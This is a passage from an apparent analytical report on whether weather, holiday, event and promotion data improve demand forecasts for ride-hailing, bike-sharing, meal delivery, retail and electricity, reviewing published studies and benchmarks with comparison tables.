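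Some leaks appear only at certain times of year. Alfalah studied an electricity auction in Great Britain that closes at 09:50 local time. A vendor's forecasts based on the 06:00 UTC run of the US weather model GFS arrive at about 09:33 UTC. In winter this is 17 minutes before the auction closes, but in summer the auction closes at 08:50 UTC, so they arrive 43 minutes too late. Choosing the latest run by its start time therefore picked one that wasn't yet available when the auction closed on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days, so a check in January would have found almost nothing wrong.

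These errors can make forecasts look better or worse. Choosing runs by start time, rather than using runs that were complete in time, made the vendor's summer demand forecasts look up to 24% more accurate for the morning auction. For an afternoon auction, it made one set of forecasts look 9% less accurate. The company should therefore check publication times even when the results look plausible, and repeat the check from time to time, because Alfalah found that publication delays changed over the years.

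A variable that passes every test can still make forecasts less accurate later if its data feed stops. The company can rerun the test with the rain input missing to see how much accuracy it would lose. *Exogenous Dropout* (2026) proposes limiting the damage by randomly setting each external variable to zero during training, so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. A simpler safeguard is to keep the baseline model running as a backup.

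### When a lower error changes nothing

A more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes a decision. Suppose one courier can deliver 25 orders in a shift. On an ordinary Tuesday, adding rain data lowers a district's forecast from 391 to 385 orders, closer to the 380 that arrive, but the company schedules 16 couriers either way. On a holiday, adding holiday data lowers the forecast from 300 to 225 orders, closer to the 222 that arrive, and the company schedules 9 couriers instead of 12.

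A more accurate forecast helps only if it arrives in time to act on. If couriers receive their shifts a week ahead, a better forecast for tomorrow comes too late to change them. The company should then test the variable in forecasts made seven days ahead, when rain forecasts are much less reliable.

A more accurate forecast doesn't always change how much stock a business orders. A restaurant that buys bread rolls in boxes of 50 will often order the same number of boxes after a small change in the forecast. Many shops also hold enough stock for an unusually busy day, so their orders depend on the upper end of the forecast range. A variable that improves only the middle of the range won't change what they buy. Hewamalage and colleagues cite research on Walmart's M5 sales data in which simple methods could outperform more sophisticated machine learning when the researchers judged them on stock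 management instead of forecast error.

The most direct test is to replay the staffing decisions as well as the forecasts. For each past day, the company applies its staffing rule to the forecasts with and without weather data, and counts the idle courier hours and late deliveries that would have followed. It can then estimate the cost of each and compare the saving with the price of the weather feed.

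## How much accuracy has improved in practice

Adding external variables has cut demand forecast error by more than half in some published tests and raised it by almost a third in others. Some of the largest gains come from promotions and opening days, which a company sets itself. Many of the weather results also rely on observed weather, which no company would have had when making the forecast.

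### Ride-hailing a week ahead

The largest transport test is *RideBench*, which researchers at DiDi and South China University of Technology published in October 2026. Its data cover 200 areas over four years in half-hour steps, or about 14 million rows. The trained models were fitted on the first three years, tuned on the next six months and tested on the last six. A yearly holiday in the test period therefore appears only three times in the training data.

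Each area has nine series to forecast. To protect its business, DiDi altered the values and removed the names of the series, so some may measure something other than demand, such as the number of available drivers. The weather input is a single number for how disruptive the weather is. Holidays are grouped as public, traditional or Western. Large events are divided into those that mainly change daytime travel and those that can also change evening travel.

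The models received four weeks of history and forecast the following week. The table shows the WAPE, and the last column compares the two before it.

| Test periods | Average of recent weeks | Best model using only history | Best model with external variables | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.85% | 10.77% | 10.43% | 3% |
| Disruptive weather | 15.09% | 13.84% | 12.69% | 8% |
| Holidays | 17.01% | 14.86% | 12.82% | 14% |
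| Large events | 12.24% | 11.25% | 11.00% | 2% |

PMDformer, a neural network, was the best history-only model in all four rows. Among models with external variables, TiDE was best overall and on holidays, while CrossLinear, another neural network, was best in disruptive weather and around events.

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from modelling past values well. PMDformer's overall error was 16% lower than the simple average's, and adding external variables removed only another 3%. These variables did more to reduce large errors, since the lowest overall RMSE fell by 6%. They helped most on holidays, but even the best holiday forecasts were less accurate than the average forecast.

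Because these comparisons are between different models, *RideBench* also ran several models with and without the external variables. TiDE improved the most, by an average of 10.4% over the three kinds of affected period. A company that already has a good history-only model should expect a smaller improvement, because part of TiDE's gain only brought it up to PMDformer's level. With external variables, TiDE's WAPE in those periods was on average only 7% below PMDformer's.

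The 3% overall gain is also fragile. Zhu and colleagues tested TiDE on the same data and got a WAPE of 10.81%, almost the same as the 10.83% of their best history-only model. The two groups set up TiDE differently, which seems to have changed its error about as much as the external variables did in *RideBench*. Some designs also gain little from the extra inputs. DAG, a network that received the holiday information, had a WAPE of 14.76% on holidays, hardly better than PMDformer's 14.86%.

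### Chronos-2 and differences between areas

The pretrained model Chronos-2 had an overall WAPE of 10.89% without training on DiDi's data. With external variables, it was more accurate than PMDformer in disruptive weather (13.63%) but not on holidays (15.23%) or around large events (11.55%).

*RideBench* attributes the small holiday gain to the encoding of holidays as category codes, whose meaning a pretrained model has not learned. Chronos-2's short input history is probably just as important. TiDE could learn the effect of a festival from three years of training data, while Chronos-2 had only the four weeks before each forecast. Those weeks rarely contain an earlier example of the same holiday, but they usually include some bad weather.

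The amount of training data also affected which model was best. In a separate test, the researchers evaluated models on the same ten areas while increasing the number of training areas from 10 to 200. Chronos-2, which is pretrained, performed strongly against models trained on ten areas, but the trained models kept improving as more areas were added. A company that operates in a few districts may therefore do well with a pretrained model, while one with hundreds has enough data to train its own.

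Including more areas helped, even though areas respond differently to the same conditions. In the DiDi data, holidays raised demand in most areas, by very different amounts, and lowered it in some. Demand shifted before a holiday began, varied during it and rebounded when people travelled home. Some days further from the holiday were quieter than usual, perhaps because people had moved their trips into it. Even TiDE's forecasts followed these changes only partly.

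### Eight weeks ahead

The advantage of external variables disappeared when the models forecast eight weeks at once. ModernTCN, which uses only history, had the lowest WAPE at 12.62%. The best model with external variables, CrossLinear, had 12.93%, and TiDE had 13.28%.

TiDE did better on other measures. It had the lowest RMSE, though by only 0.1%, and its daily totals followed the actual ups and downs best, with a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.33 for ModernTCN. A company that wants to know which weeks will be busy might still prefer it.

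The result is surprising for holidays, whose dates are as certain eight weeks ahead as one week ahead. *RideBench* suggests that weekly patterns and slow changes in demand matter more over eight weeks, and that current models may not make full use of external variables at this range. The evidence is limited, because six months of test data contain only three eight-week periods that don't overlap.

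The models even had an unrealistic advantage in this test because they received the weather factor for all eight weeks, and no weather service can predict a particular rainy day two months ahead.

### Observed or forecast weather

*RideBench* describes its weather factor as known in advance but doesn't say whether the values are observations or forecasts issued at the time. Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *RideBench*, use the same data and state that their weather inputs are observations from the period being forecast. The weather in *RideBench* is therefore probably observed too.

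If so, the 8% gain in disruptive weather is too optimistic for daily use. In Ludwig and colleagues' British electricity test, weather forecasts gave 78% of the benefit of observed weather one day ahead and 64% six days ahead. If ride-hailing forecasts lost a similar share, the 8% gain would shrink to about 5 or 6%, and the holiday gain would not change.

### Promotions, opening days and closures

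Zhu and colleagues compared models on five datasets, and their results show how much the gain in accuracy depends on the inputs. The table gives the WAPE of the best history-only model, Loki (their own model, which estimates event effects separately) and the best other model with known-future variables.

| Dataset | Known-future inputs | Longest lead time | History only | Best other model | Loki |
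|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride-hailing | Weather factor, holidays, events | 7 days | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Beijing taxis | Holidays, temperature, wind, type of weather | 1 day | 18.0% | 16.9% | 16.0% |
| Walmart sales (M5) | Prices, promotions, food-assistance days, events | 28 days | 9.8% | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| Rossmann drugstores | Promotions, opening days, public and school holidays | 28 days | 15.9% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
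| Seoul bike rentals | Weather, operating status, holidays | 1 day | 42.4% | 27.8% | 27.2% |

Loki's error was 45% lower than the best history-only model's on the Rossmann data and 36% lower on the Seoul data, but only 6% lower on the Walmart data, where no other model with known-future variables beat the best history-only model.

The gains came from including the variables' future values. Three other models received only past values of the same variables, and their best result was never more than 0.3% better than the best result from the history-only models. Data on last month's promotions does little to help a model predict next month's sales unless the model also receives the dates of upcoming promotions.

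The models behind the large Rossmann gain also used promotions and opening days as inputs, so the gain doesn't show that holidays are this valuable. About 17% of the sales values are zero, and a model that is given a shop's closing days can predict zero sales for those days almost perfectly.

Results for Loki's base model give a rough idea of how much the different inputs contributed. The base model uses opening days but not promotions or holidays, and its MAE was 25% below that of the best history-only model. Adding promotions and holidays with Loki's event steps reduced the remaining error by another 27%. The first reduction isn't due to opening days alone, because the base model also has a different design from the history-only model, and the study doesn't separate the effects of promotions and holidays.

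In Seoul, holidays account for very little of the gain. The base model with weather and operating status had an MAE 34% lower than that of the best history-only model, and the holiday steps reduced the remaining error by only 3%.

Closures may explain most of the Seoul gain. The bike service was closed for 0.8% of the hours in the training data but 12.7% of those in the test period. If a history-only model forecast average rentals for every closed hour, then for every 100 test hours it would predict about 12.7 hours' worth of rentals that never happened, compared with 87.3 hours' worth that did. That error alone would add 14.6 points to the WAPE, close to the full 15.2-point gap between the history-only model and Loki. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can adjust its forecasts once a closure has begun. Still, the result is weak evidence for the value of weather, especially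 since the test covers only one series over 73 days.

Each of the 70 Walmart series covers the sales of a whole department, so a price cut on one product, or an event that affects only a few, may hardly change the total. Neither the Walmart nor the Rossmann data include weather, so they can't show whether weather data helps forecast shop sales.

### Bike-sharing in Washington

A bike-share operator would want to know the effect of weather without closures. In *Spatial Dependency Patterns in Weather-Enhanced Bike-Share Demand Forecasting in Washington DC*, Kabir and Zisha come closer to measuring this. They used 251,633 trips from January 2026 and divided the city into 64 zones, each about 1.5 km across. They trained two versions of a neural network, one for members and one for casual riders, to forecast the next half-hour from the last two hours of pickups and drop-offs in all the zones.

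Adding the weather inputs raised R², the share of variation that the model explains, by 4.2% for members and 18.3% for casual riders. Kabir and Zisha conclude that weather data help forecasts far more for casual riders than for members. In the daily data, the correlation between temperature and trips was 0.7 for casual riders and 0.29 for members, which supports the idea that casual riders are more sensitive to the weather.

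But the percentages exaggerate the difference in forecast accuracy, because the same increase in R² is a larger percentage when R² starts low. Converting the percentages into forecast errors reverses the order.

| | Members | Casual riders |
|---|---|---|
| R² without the inputs | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| R² with the inputs | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reduction in unexplained variation | 15% | 10% |
| Implied reduction in RMSE | 8% | 5% |

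Casual riders made only 46,304 trips, or about one per zone every hour, so much of each count is random variation that better inputs can't remove.

Much of the improvement may come from time inputs rather than weather, because the version without weather also lacked the hour, the day of the week and the weekend indicator. Its only clue to the time of day was the last two hours of trips. A fair test would keep the time inputs in both versions. The test also covered only about the last six days of one winter month, and the weather data came from an archive of past conditions for a single point in the city.

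In another bike-share study, *Demand Forecasting with Machine-Learning Models for Bike-Sharing-Systems based on Open Data*, Wirtgen, Kowald and Luderschmidt used an automatic procedure to choose inputs for Chicago, Madrid, Oslo and Toronto. The procedure, which selects variables that are related to rentals and don't duplicate each other, kept temperature, humidity and wind speed in all four cities. The study didn't run the final models without weather, so it doesn't show how much these inputs improved accuracy.

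### Meal delivery

The main study of meal delivery, the service in this report's running example, found no gain in accuracy. Hess, Spinler and Winkenbach (2020), in *Real-time Demand Forecasting for an Urban Delivery Platform*, used orders from a European company whose couriers deliver restaurant meals by bicycle. They divided each city into squares (1 km² in Paris, for example) and forecast the number of orders in each square for short periods such as an hour.

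They tested four groups of extra inputs:

- the time of day, day of the week and whether it was a working day
- orders placed in advance and the recent share of discounted orders
- the number of people, restaurants and other businesses nearby
- temperature, wind, humidity, daylight and a summary of the weather

None of the added inputs improved the forecasts, and some made the models overfit to random variation in the training data. Hess and colleagues conclude that, at least for this company, past orders already contained all the useful information.

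The test made it hard for weather data to improve the forecasts, partly because the models with extra inputs forecast each period from the orders in the periods just before it, which already reflected any rain that had begun. The delivery company in the example forecasts a day ahead, so it can't use such recent orders.

The weather data were also crude. They came from stations near airports, so every square in a city had the same values. Rain entered only through the weather summary, which was −1, 0 or +1. Many squares had no orders in most hours, and each model had only several hundred to a few thousand rows of training data. At 12 opening hours a day, 1,000 hourly rows cover about 12 weeks, which may include only a few rainy evenings.

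Hess and colleagues still consider weather the most promising of the extra inputs and expect more from local data. Their study is a good reason not to assume that weather will improve forecasts for the next hour, but it doesn't show whether a rain forecast would help predict a district's total for the following day.

### Weather in shop and online sales

The clearest evidence that weather can improve a sales forecast comes from online fashion. In *The Value of Weather Information for E-Commerce Operations*, Steinker, Hoberg and Thonemann (2017) added weather data to daily sales forecasts for Europe's largest online fashion retailer. This reduced the error by an average of 8.6% to 12.2%, and by up to 50.6% on summer weekends.

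People buy fewer clothes online when the weather is good, presumably because they are outdoors. Bad weather raises sales much less, according to *What role does weather play in e-commerce operations?*, the University of Cologne's summary of the study. A straight-line effect of sunshine would therefore be wrong for this retailer, because it would predict equally large changes in both directions. The study covers two and a half years, and so only two or three summers. The 50.6% figure is also the largest improvement found, and summer weekends make up only about 7% of the year.

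The researchers also estimate that using weather information to plan warehouse staffing could cut excess costs by 11.6%, but this estimate assumes perfect information. A replay of past decisions at one warehouse suggested savings of several hundred thousand euros.

Weather also changes sales in physical shops. Roth Tran (2019), in *Sellin' in the Rain*, studied daily sales at a US clothing and sporting goods brand's shops. A one-day departure of one standard deviation from normal weather changed sales by about 10%, measured over four weeks so that postponed purchases would cancel out. Few purchases moved to another day. The later journal version found that the effect remained after allowing for customers who switched between indoor and outdoor shops or bought on the company's website.

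These shop results measure the effect of weather on sales, not the accuracy of a forecast. A 10% effect helps a forecaster only if the weather can be predicted well enough when the shop orders stock. Weather also had less effect in places where customers were used to it, so a national chain can't assume that 10 mm of rain has the same effect in Seattle as in Phoenix.

The benefit probably also depends on the product. Dijkshoorn's master's thesis, *Predicting sales peaks of weather related products by a STAR model*, found that temperature improved online sales forecasts for products that people buy because of the weather. A forecast for a whole department might benefit less, because higher sales of fans on a hot day could partly offset lower sales of heaters. Holidays can matter more than weather for fresh-food shops. In the German bakeries Huber studied, using past holiday effects cut the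 error on special days by 57%.

### Temperature and electricity demand

Electricity has more weather studies than any other sector, but few of them test temperature alone. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (2026) gives a simple way to do it. For each area, it fits three regressions to hourly demand:

1. The first uses only the hour, the day of the week and the time of year.
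2. The second adds the current temperature and its square, so that demand can rise in both cold and hot weather.
3. The third adds smoothed temperatures, which allow for the slow response of buildings.

The increase in R² from the first regression to the second, on data not used for fitting, shows how much temperature adds to the calendar. The increase from the second to the third shows how much past temperatures add.

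The effect of temperature on demand can differ greatly between neighbouring zones in the same dataset. In one zone, temperature and its square explained 71% of the variation in demand, and in another only 1%. Temperature could explain similarly little in a zone where a factory uses most of the electricity. The 71% overstates what a forecaster would gain, because the calculation left out the calendar, and the season explains part of the same variation. The study's forecasting method, which uses temperature, did better in the zones where temperature added more.

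Haben and colleagues made the most direct comparison, for local supply lines in Bracknell. Adding temperature mostly made those forecasts worse, and no day-ahead MAPE improved by more than 1.5%. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* cites another study that dropped temperature because it had little effect on accuracy. It also cites one in which temperature accounted for about half the variation in demand at local transformers, though the season may explain much of that variation.

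In France, by contrast, removing temperature raised the error of Zimmermann and Ziel's national model by 18%. De Vilmarest and colleagues also studied French demand but gave weather forecasts to every version of their model, so their results don't include a comparison with and without weather data.

Adding several variables together cut the error by about a quarter in both the British midday study and the Baden-Württemberg one.

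The gain was smaller in *EnergyBench* (2026), a live benchmark of day-ahead forecasts for the Belgian, French, Dutch and joint German-Luxembourg power markets. External variables reduced Chronos-2's error by at most 10% for electricity demand, compared with 28 to 40% for prices and 51 to 66% for wind and solar output. A wind farm's output depends almost entirely on the wind over the next day, while tomorrow's demand usually resembles today's. A single average for "energy" can therefore make weather look much more useful for forecasting demand than it is.

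*EnergyBench* also includes a case where external variables made forecasts worse. TimesFM 2.5 can't take them directly, so a separate linear regression estimated their effects from the last 28 days. This raised the model's error for electricity demand by 31%, because the regression extrapolated poorly. A regression fitted to four weeks of mild weather, for example, has little data on how demand responds to the first cold spell.

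Weather data are more useful where many buildings have rooftop solar panels. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) compared models with and without external variables on three datasets. On all three, the variables improved forecasts from both Chronos-2 and a Transformer trained on the data, and the gains were largest on the two with a lot of rooftop solar power. In the third, calendar inputs were important because industry uses less electricity on holidays.

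*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in local networks. Including solar radiation clearly improved the predicted range of demand around noon. Without external variables, the noon error also grew slightly faster as the lead time increased from one to four days. But the weather data in this test were equally good at every lead time, unlike real forecasts, and the study removed all the external variables together.

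### Results by sector

The table collects the main results, including several from earlier sections. A minus sign means a lower error. The percentages use different error measures and baselines, so small differences between rows mean little. For ride-hailing, taxis, Seoul bikes and the two drugstore and supermarket datasets, the percentages compare the best model that uses external variables to the best model that doesn't. These two models may also differ in design.

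| Sector and test | External variables | Lead time | Change in error | Future weather used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, all periods (*RideBench*) | Weather, holidays, events | Up to 7 days | −3% | Probably observed |
| Ride-hailing, holidays | The same | Up to 7 days | −14% | Probably observed |
| Ride-hailing, disruptive weather | The same | Up to 7 days | −8% | Probably observed |
| Ride-hailing, large events | The same | Up to 7 days | −2% | Probably observed |
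| Ride-hailing, all periods | The same | Up to 8 weeks | +2% | Probably observed |
| Beijing taxis (Zhu and colleagues) | Holidays, weather | Up to 1 day | −11% | Observed |
| Taxis at the Barclays Center, New York | Event indicators | 1 day | −20% | Not part of the comparison |
| Seoul bikes (Zhu and colleagues) | Weather, operating status, holidays | Up to 1 day | −36% | Observed |
| Washington bikes (Kabir and Zisha) | Weather, hour, weekday | 30 minutes | −5% to −8% | Observed |
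| Visitors to the Fukui summit park | Weather | 3 days | −17% | Issued forecasts |
| Meal delivery (Hess and colleagues) | Weather, calendar, neighbourhood, discounts | Next period | No gain | Airport weather stations |
| Rossmann drugstores (Zhu and colleagues) | Promotions, opening days, holidays | Up to 28 days | −45% | None |
| Walmart departments (Zhu and colleagues) | Prices, promotions, events | Up to 28 days | −6% | None |
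| German bakeries, special days | Past holiday effects | 2 days | −57% | None |
| Online fashion (Steinker and colleagues) | Weather | – | −9% to −12% | Weather forecasts |
| Electricity, Great Britain at midday | Weather | 1 day | −25% | Issued forecasts, corrected |
| Electricity, Baden-Württemberg | Weather, Sundays and holidays | Up to 1 day | −27% | Observed |
| Electricity, European markets (*EnergyBench*) | Several, added together | 1 day | At most −10% | Live test |
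| Electricity, Germany | Holidays | Up to 1 year | −14% | Not part of the comparison |
| Electricity, Bracknell supply lines (Haben and colleagues) | Temperature | Up to 4 days | +5% | Issued forecasts |
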